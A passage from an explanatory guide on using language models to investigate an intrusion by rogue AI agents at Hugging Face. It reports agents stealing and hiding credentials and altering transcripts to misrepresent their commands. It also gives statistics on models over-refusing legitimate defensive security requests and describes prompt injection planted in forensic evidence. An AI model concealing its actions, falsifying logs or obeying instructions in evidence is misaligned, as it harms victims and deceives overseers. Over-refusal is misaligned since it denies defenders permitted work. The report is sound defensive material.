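Hugging Face also used the analysis to separate the attack's real effects from decoy activity. Its disclosure does not explain what the decoys were. The company had good reason to check every apparent success, because a log from the attacker's machine may record an agent's attempt to read secrets but not whether it succeeded. OpenAI describes one agent that tried to read a server's credentials and was denied access.

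The agents also read an internal database that supports dataset processing. noze reports that the agents never wrote to it and that Hugging Face's network records ruled out bulk copying, though from the agents' side this could have looked like the theft of the whole database.

Comparing two sets of records also gives some protection against altered logs. Agents at OpenAI had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Hugging Face used different logs, but agents from the same tests controlled the machine those logs came from.

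The agents passed data to each other through public repositories, so outsiders could also examine some of the evidence. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on more than 500 files the agents left there.

### Three quarters of the secrets were unreadable

The agents compressed much of the data they sent, scrambled it with a key and split it into pieces. This hid the stolen credentials from plain-text searches of the logs.

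A responder can search for access tokens by looking for the characters they normally begin with. This will find tokens that an agent sent as plain text but miss any that it compressed and scrambled, because those characters no longer appear in the log. To find these, the responder has to put the pieces in the right order, reverse the scrambling with the correct key, decompress the result and search again.

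According to noze, a simple search recovered only 25% of the secrets that decoding did. A team that replaced only those would have left the other 75% of the stolen credentials working. In May, attackers needed only one working stolen credential to take Grafana Labs' code.

The true share may be lower than a quarter. The percentage compares the simple search with what Hugging Face found after decoding most of the concealed data. Any secrets in the data it didn't decode would be missing from both counts.

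The figure shows how much decoding helped, regardless of who or what worked out the method, so it does not measure GLM-5.2's performance. noze reports that Hugging Face used the model to break the concealment scheme, decode the data and build an interface for exploring the results. Once somebody knows the scheme and the key, a short conventional program can decode the remaining data. An experienced analyst might have worked out the scheme without a model, though perhaps more slowly.

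### The headlines about containment

Many news reports credited GLM-5.2 with stopping the attack. The South China Morning Post's headline was *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026), and TechRadar made a similar claim in one version of its headline for *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026). Fortune (2026) wrote that Hugging Face had used the model to detect the attack. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) uses "stopping" in its headline, but the article describes Hugging Face using the model to analyse data from the hack.

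Hugging Face's own account supports only the last description. The company mentions GLM-5.2 in connection with the forensic analysis but doesn't identify the model that sorts its alerts.

| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| sorting alerts | a language model that Hugging Face did not name |
| cutting network access | security staff |
| retrieving the agents' logs | security staff |
| decoding data, rebuilding the timeline, listing credentials | staff using GLM-5.2 |
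| revoking credentials, rebuilding servers | Hugging Face's teams |

The order of events also supports this. Staff were already acting to stop the intrusion when they retrieved the agents' logs, so GLM-5.2 can't have analysed the logs before then. *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (EconoTimes, October 2026) dates the model's work to after the security team had contained the intrusion.

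OpenAI's July statement is a little less clear. In it, OpenAI credits Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with detecting and stopping the activity, so automated tools may have helped. OpenAI also says Hugging Face had begun "containment and forensic reconstruction with their own open-source models", which could mean that the models did both. But neither company describes GLM-5.2 disconnecting a server or revoking a credential.

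A company preparing for a similar attack could use a model like GLM-5.2 to help it understand a large log. It would still need alerts that reach somebody on a Saturday, and staff with the authority to take systems offline.

### Credentials to revoke

Analysis can still make containment more complete. Cutting the network connection on 13 July stopped the agents from using the servers they controlled, but a stolen cloud password could work from anywhere. Hugging Face had to know which credentials the agents had touched before it could be confident it had revoked them all. GLM-5.2 helped to list those credentials, and staff had to decide what to replace.

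Hugging Face also began replacing other secrets as a precaution. This was sensible because the company had not decoded everything and its list of credentials could be incomplete. There seems to be no public record of when it revoked each credential, so outsiders cannot tell how many revocations depended on the model's work.

OpenAI's investigation provided a partial check. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from OpenAI's conference talk that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI's technical report states more precisely that Hugging Face had already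 replaced two of the credentials, but does not give the total.

Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Together with the two credentials, these indicators of compromise showed the companies that they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI made its involvement public the next day.

### Hours instead of days

Hugging Face estimates that AI agents let it complete in hours an analysis that would usually take days. This is plausible, since a person who spent one minute on each of the 6,280 clusters would need about 105 hours, or 13 eight-hour days. However, five people could do it in less than three days, and an experienced team would write programs to sort the log and skip much of the repetition.

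The estimate also can't cover the whole investigation. On 16 July, three days after cutting off the agents, Hugging Face was still assessing whether they had reached customer data. It published the detailed timeline on 27 July. GLM-5.2 probably made the first pass much faster, which is valuable when stolen credentials may still work, but people needed considerably longer to establish what had happened.

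Nobody appears to have published a comparison in which another model, or a human team working without a model, analysed the same log. There is no published error rate either. Hugging Face evidently found GLM-5.2's results good enough to use, but another model might have been faster or missed less.

The METR and Redwood investigation illustrates how such an analysis can go wrong. Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of their reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They at first took "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit to OpenAI, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had been organising much of the others' work. Such a mistake can go unnoticed in a timeline because the events still fit together. OpenAI's later findings support Hugging Face's general account of the intrusion,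 but nobody has publicly checked the individual conclusions that GLM-5.2 helped to produce.

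## Choosing and running a model for forensic work

The provider of a hosted model may run a separate program, called a classifier, that blocks requests showing signs of an attack. The provider has also trained the model itself to decline some requests. Intrusion logs can trigger either kind of refusal because they contain the attacker's commands.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledged this problem in February, five months before Hugging Face's requests were blocked. OpenAI wrote that it can be hard to tell a defensive action from a harmful one, and that while it adjusted its automated monitors, they might get in the way of security professionals.

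### Refusals in a defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B responded to 2,390 legitimate requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if the model declined, deflected the question or gave only vague advice.

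| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| malware analysis | 34.3% |
| vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| incident response | 18.9% |
| log analysis | 0% |
| all requests | 12.2% |

The students' questions about logs shared little wording with attacks, whereas Hugging Face submitted large amounts of raw attack commands and malicious code. For a responder submitting material like Hugging Face's, the rate for malware analysis is probably a better guide than the zero for log analysis.

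Claude refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Running a model locally removes the provider's classifier, but the model may still refuse because of its training.

Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers rewrote the first group without those statements, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the statements probably had some effect. Attackers often claim to be security researchers, and training may have made the models more likely to refuse requests that include such claims. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for requests that both mentioned authorisation and used words such as "exploit", but this figure is very uncertain because the published percentages imply that the group had only about ten requests.

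Avoiding suspicious words may not help much either. Campbell and colleagues trained one program to predict refusals from the overall meaning of a request and another to predict them from suspicious words and claims of authorisation. Given one refused and one answered request, the first program picked out the refused one about 83% of the time. The second did so 57% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

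These models date from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date. Training can also reduce the problem. *PurpCode* (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter coding model on two sets of harmless requests that sounded security-related, one of 750 and one of 589. The model answered more than 90% of them and refused less often than OpenAI's o4-mini, but writing code is a different job from investigating an intrusion.

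Refusals were still a problem in August 2026, when Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. No recent study seems to measure how often current models refuse requests involving real intrusion logs.

### Access for verified defenders

After the July intrusion, Diana Kelley, Noma Security's security chief, argued that no leading provider offered legitimate responders a verified way around the safeguards. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports her recommendation to keep a vetted, self-hosted model as a backup. The recommendation is sound, but her criticism was only partly right. OpenAI had been piloting a scheme for verified defenders since February, and in July Anthropic had a free programme for defenders whose work its safeguards interrupted. However, OpenAI's June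 list of uses for verified defenders included malware analysis but not incident response.

OpenAI added incident response when it reorganised the scheme on 10 August. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced two levels of access. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds specialised models for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three on 6 October. *Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic) says the lowest, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis. The other two are for teams with permission to test systems by attacking them.

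Blue and Defense Access suit most responders. Their conditions, as of late November and early December 2026, are:

| | Daybreak Blue | Defense Access |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | individuals and organisations | individuals and organisations |
| Models with fewer refusals | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and later versions |
| Account security | for individuals, a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key | multi-factor login, and API keys replaced at least every seven days |
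| Data | zero retention is not included | Anthropic keeps the data unless the customer has an exemption |
| Target for a decision | none published | two days |
| Work for clients | not covered | needs a separate approval |

From 15 December, Anthropic will also require phishing-resistant login and will no longer accept long-lived API keys. A company that relies on Defense Access should test its setup after that date, because an old script could otherwise fail during an incident.

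OpenAI says its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards under Blue, so a responder with Blue access may have to choose between the strongest model and one that is less likely to refuse. Red relaxes the safeguards on both, but only organisations can get it. Red does not automatically include GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers would get that model at first.

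Approval doesn't end all refusals. OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the screening therefore made little difference for the general model. Log analysis doesn't require building an exploit, so the general model should complete far more than 2% of a responder's requests, but OpenAI gives no figure for incident response.

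Both schemes are much more useful to a company that joins before an incident. The agents at Hugging Face had administrator-level access within hours, so even Anthropic's two-day target would have been too slow. Approval may also have no effect until somebody turns the access on. Daybreak is off by default, and on several Claude plans an administrator has to assign the access to a workspace or role. Each security team should submit a harmless but realistic sample of attack logs to check that its access works.

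### How well models read logs

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SecLog-Bench*, tested whether models could tell how far an attack had progressed. They simulated 29 attacks and prepared 216 short collections of evidence, which combined records from a computer, an application and the network. For each collection, the model had to choose one of four answers:

- preparation, if a suspicious request had arrived but nothing showed the server acting on it
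- execution, if the server had processed the request and carried out a related operation
- result, if the records showed a consequence, such as data leaving
- not enough evidence to decide

Each answer was correct for 54 of the collections, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Weights | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 44.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | closed | 37.5% |
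| Qwen3.6-Plus | closed | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | open | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | open | 23.2% |

With 216 cases, each score has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so none of the open-weight models did clearly better than guessing. These results don't show how today's best open-weight models would do, because the DeepSeek version dates from May 2025 and the other three are small. The closed models are also no longer their makers' newest.

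The models were worst at recognising results, which they identified only about a quarter of the time on average. This is a serious weakness, because responders need to know whether an attempted theft succeeded. The task was also easier than a real responder's, because the researchers had already picked out the relevant records and linked them.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reported some more encouraging results. It tested five models on logs from 51 scenarios, using four tasks: judging whether an alert was real, finding how an attacker kept access, finding movement to other machines, and finding stolen data. Several models did well at finding stolen data. When a model correctly identified an attack, its explanation was usually accurate.

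The main problem was false alarms. Models often treated harmless activity as an attack, especially if it involved unusual names or happened many times. Smaller models sometimes matched or outperformed larger ones, so a company may not need the biggest model it can run.

Condensing the logs also helped some models on every task. In one scenario, ordinary software reduced 1,229,728 lines to 5,198 by recording which program acted on which file or connection. A shorter log costs less to process and is easier for a person to check.

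### Correct guesses

A model can also give the right answer without evidence for it. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, used logs from AI agents that had carried out simulated banking tasks. In one case, an agent read a bill and sent money to the account number on it. The agent's notes gave its source as `in-3`, but the researchers withheld the table showing which record had that label. A Claude Sonnet model correctly named the bill as the source, but it had guessed what the label meant.

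In 28 cases, the model needed the missing table to identify the source. The correct answer was that the source couldn't be determined, but the model named one in 26 of them. In 22 of those 26, its answer matched the full record. A test that compared only the final answers would have counted those 22 guesses as successes. When the researchers supplied the table, the evidence supported more of the model's answers. An ordinary program that followed the same rules resolved the cases correctly, so an investigator wouldn't need a model for this check.

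Models sometimes invent evidence as well. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark, DFIR-Metric, in which models showed good knowledge of forensics but failed at multi-step tasks and described files that weren't in the evidence.

Software can catch some of these errors. *HunterAgent* (2026) has a language model propose what an attacker did, then uses fixed rules to reject proposals that break them. Even with the older open-weight model Llama 3 70B, 85% of the reported findings were correct. But hosted models found more of the attack, and the rules can't recover a step that the model never proposed. An investigation cost about 19 cents on average and took 43 seconds, so a team could repeat it and compare the results.

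### Open-weight models at the end of 2026

The published forensic scores above don't establish which open-weight model is best now. GLM-5.2 is a sensible first choice for a company with a large server, because Hugging Face has already used it on a real intrusion. Other large models worth testing include the latest versions of Moonshot's Kimi, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. All four models come from Chinese developers.

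Candidates for a single workstation include Qwen3.8-27B, Google's Gemma 4 26B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Smaller models are cheaper to run, but all three followed hostile instructions in at least some of Breitinger and colleagues' experiments.

A company can narrow the list with public test material. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) provides 25 simulated incidents with 229 questions, along with 135 alerts, some of them false. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) has 7,542 questions about 57 tables of Microsoft security logs. *DiagChain* (2026) presents attacks with different amounts of irrelevant material, which would show whether a model that does well on tidy evidence fails on a raw log. Because a model may have been trained on the public questions, the company should also test it on a private log from an old incident of its own, which can't have been in the training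 data.

### How much memory a model needs

The space that a model's weights take up depends on the number of parameters and the precision with which each is stored:

*bytes for the weights = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8*

Z.ai's GLM-5, an earlier model in the same series as GLM-5.2, has 744 billion parameters. At four bits each, its weights need 372 GB (744 billion × 4 ÷ 8 bytes). Qwen3-32B has 32.8 billion parameters.

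| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, 744 billion parameters | 1,488 GB | 744 GB | 372 GB |
| Qwen3-32B, 32.8 billion parameters | 65.6 GB | 32.8 GB | 16.4 GB |

The real files may be larger. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, for example, stores an extra 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number. At that rate, 744 billion parameters need about 419 GB. Publishers often leave some parts of a model at higher precision, which adds more. Before buying or renting hardware, the team should add up the file sizes on the download page of the exact version it plans to use.

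Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. This makes them faster, but the server normally still has to keep all the weights in memory. A server with eight 80 GB graphics processors has 640 GB of graphics memory, which is enough for the 419 GB version.

That space is necessary because the model also stores intermediate results for every token it has read. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, each of which stores two sets of 8 × 128 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the calculation is:

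*64 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes per token*

A log excerpt of 30,000 tokens therefore needs about 8 GB. With 16.4 GB of compressed weights, the total is roughly 24 GB, which fits on one 32 GB card. An excerpt of 100,000 tokens needs about 26 GB on top of the weights, which would require a second card.

Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on a server with two such cards. At 16 bits, the weights alone would have exceeded the cards' combined 64 GB, so they must have compressed the model or kept part of it in the server's main memory. Compression can reduce accuracy, so a team should test the compressed version it will use.

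A large log won't fit in one request. If each of the 17,613 actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction took 100 tokens, the log would be about 1.8 million tokens long. Software would have to divide it into parts, and someone would then have to check that the model hadn't missed connections between them.

### From a log to a timeline

Suppose the security team from the earlier example confirms that Ines installed the hijacked version of `example-pkg`. An authorised person should immediately disconnect her laptop and revoke the credentials on it, without waiting for a model to explain what happened. The team can then collect records from the laptop and the company's cloud account.

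The team should save the original files somewhere the model can't write to, calculate a hash of each, store the hashes separately, and do all further work on copies. If someone later asks whether the model or an analyst altered the evidence, the team can hash the originals again and compare the results with the stored hashes.

Next, a program replaces each secret in the copies with a label, using the same one each time that secret appears. If one cloud key becomes `SECRET_01` throughout, the model can still match the key from the laptop to its later use in the cloud. Replacing every secret with "removed" would hide that connection. The team keeps the list of labels and real values away from the model.

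The program has to decode hidden data before it can replace any secrets in that data. At Hugging Face, a plain search would have found only a quarter of the secrets that decoding revealed. Decoding and replacement should therefore happen on the company's own machines, because an empty search for passwords doesn't show that a log is safe to send to a hosted model.

Ordinary software should also extract the times, network addresses and file names, because it will do so the same way every time. Time zones need particular care. If Ines's laptop records local time and the cloud service records UTC, a theft can appear to happen after the attacker has already used the stolen key. The software converts everything to UTC and numbers each record:

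| Record | Time (UTC) | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 09:14:02 | laptop | npm installs `example-pkg` 1.2.3 |
| R2 | 09:14:05 | laptop | a program started by npm reads the cloud credentials file |
| R3 | 09:14:09 | laptop | the same program connects to 203.0.113.7 |
| R4 | 09:52:40 | cloud | a user of `SECRET_01` at 198.51.100.20 lists the storage folders |
| R5 | 09:53:10 | cloud | the same user asks for a backup file, and the service denies access |

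The team asks the model for a timeline, with at least one record number for each claim and "unknown" as an acceptable answer. The model might reply that the package stole `SECRET_01` and that an attacker used it to download the backup. That account sounds convincing, but the team has to check each part:

| Claim | Records cited | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The package read the credentials file. | R1, R2 | supported |
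| The package sent `SECRET_01` to an attacker. | R2, R3 | likely, but the records don't show what the program sent |
| Someone else used `SECRET_01`. | R4 | likely, if neither Ines nor a company system was using that address |
| The attacker downloaded the backup. | R5 | wrong, because the service denied access |

A program can confirm that R5 exists and that the model copied its time and address correctly, but detecting that R5 contradicts the claim takes a person or a more specific rule. The team should also look for records the model didn't cite, because a second request for the backup, made a minute later with another key, might have succeeded.

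The second claim is unproven, but the company should still replace the key, because replacing a key that nobody stole is usually little trouble. The team shouldn't report the theft as certain, though, since customers or a court may later rely on that statement.

The model can list credentials to revoke and machines to disconnect, but someone with the authority to make those changes should decide on them and carry them out. The company's payment system might depend on a key that looks suspicious, and the logs may not show that. The team should save the model's exact version, settings, prompts and answers with the case so that another investigator can retrace the work.

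### Instructions hidden in the evidence

Attackers can write some of the text that ends up in a log, such as a file's name, the contents of a note or the user-agent string a program sends to a website. If they expect a model to read the log, they can include instructions for it, just as a malicious MCP server can put instructions in a tool description.

Breitinger and colleagues tried this with open-weight models running on a workstation. They put notes on disk images and asked a model to examine the images using Autopsy, a program for digital forensics. In their demonstrations with Gemma 4 12B:

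- One note claimed that two photographs of rhinoceroses actually showed triceratopses. The model reported that there were no rhinoceros pictures.
- Another told the model to record that the disk was faulty. The model found a folder it could write to on the investigator's computer and saved the false statement there.
- A third told the model to contact a web address before it answered. The model did so, which in a real case could have alerted the suspect.

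In the third experiment, the model considered whether the note might be an attack but still followed its instructions. So a system that relies on the model to recognise hostile text can fail even when the model recognises it.

Each demonstration was a single run, and the researchers didn't measure a success rate. In wider tests, the attacks often failed because the model never opened the note. The notes misled larger models less often, but the researchers haven't yet tested the large commercial models.

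The second and third attacks needed tools for writing files and reaching the network, and a forensic model usually needs neither. The team can give it one tool that searches the numbered records and another that retrieves a few of them, and no command line. If the model has to save notes, it can have a small folder where it can't overwrite anything. Running it on an isolated network would stop it from contacting an attacker's server.

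These limits have to apply to the tools themselves. The software in the experiments could prompt the investigator to approve each action, but it also had an option to allow everything with one click. An investigator who has already approved fifty harmless searches may well choose that option.

Read-only tools would not have prevented the first attack, which changed only the model's conclusion. The photographs contradicted the note, but the model couldn't view them because its tools returned every file as text. When the researchers added a tool that supplied the images, Gemma 4 12B detected the contradiction. A model analysing an intrusion should likewise have access to records the attacker didn't control, such as the cloud provider's own log.

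The team can also mark all evidence as untrusted before the model reads it. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which one marking method reduced the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2%, though its developers warned that an attacker who knows the marking scheme may be able to imitate it. Marking is meant to keep the model from following instructions in the evidence, and may not stop it from believing a false statement such as "the backup server was offline". The team still has to check such statements against other evidence, as it would without a model.

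### Open weights in the wrong hands

An attacker can download the same open-weight model as a defender and run it without a provider watching. Public hubs also host large numbers of open-weight models that people have modified to remove their refusals, so an attacker does not need the skill to remove the safeguards themselves.

A company that uses an existing open-weight model in its own investigation adds very little to this risk, since attackers can get the model anyway. The objection applies more strongly to the developer's decision to release the weights. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia thinks that attackers are probably already using open-weight models to avoid providers' restrictions, and that defenders therefore need to know how to use them too.

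If a local model refuses a responder's request, downloading one of the modified versions is risky, because a stranger has changed the weights and current tests can't rule out a hidden backdoor. Trying another well-known model first is safer, once the responder has scanned the files and confirmed that they came from the original developer. DeGrazia's course teaches investigators to train models on their own data, which lets them adapt a model without relying on a stranger's changes.

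### Distrust of Chinese models

Some governments restrict Chinese AI products. Australia and Taiwan, for example, barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, partly because of concerns about where the data would go. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, Randolph Barr, the security chief of Cequence Security, called it ironic that Hugging Face had relied on a Chinese model, given where many cyber threats come from.

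Running the weights on an isolated server keeps data from the model's developer, but the model could still have a backdoor or reach biased conclusions. It could, for instance, be less willing to connect an attack to a particular country. Giving the model only narrow tools limits what a backdoor could do, and checking every claim against the records should catch many biased conclusions, whoever made the model. Neither precaution would reveal all the evidence a biased model left out.

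The technical reply may also be irrelevant to a government agency or contractor whose rules forbid Chinese models. Such an organisation can test open-weight models from OpenAI, Google or Mistral. These may give somewhat weaker results than the best Chinese models, but a model it can lawfully use is better than one it has to switch off during an incident.

### Using hosted and local models together

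Hosted models did best in the published tests that compared them with open-weight ones, and they don't require an expensive server. A local model is the better choice for logs that contain working credentials or large amounts of attack code. As DeGrazia points out, it also avoids the provider's usage limits and can be cheaper for large volumes of data. But a server that sits idle between incidents can easily cost more than a hosted service, so a small company might rent one when needed. It should use a separate cloud account that the intruder's stolen credentials can't open.

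The team could sensibly decode the evidence, remove the secrets and draft the first timeline locally, then give a hosted model the cleaned records and ask it to look for mistakes, without showing it the local model's conclusions. If the two models disagree about whether the backup left the company, a person knows which records to read first. The team still has to check when the models agree, since both may have made the same mistake or been misled by the same planted note.

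The team also has to decide what it is willing to send. A log with the passwords removed may still contain customers' names, internal addresses and details of an unfixed weakness. Both providers may keep what they receive. Some companies will accept this for a short, cleaned timeline but not for the full log, while a hospital or a law firm may have to do everything locally.

Ordinary approval from either provider covers only a firm's internal work, so an outside incident-response firm needs further approval to use their models for clients. Anthropic accepts separate applications for services in which the firm's staff use Claude and review the results before a client sees them. OpenAI directs firms with customer-facing work to a partner programme. Until it has the right approval, the firm can use a local model for client work.
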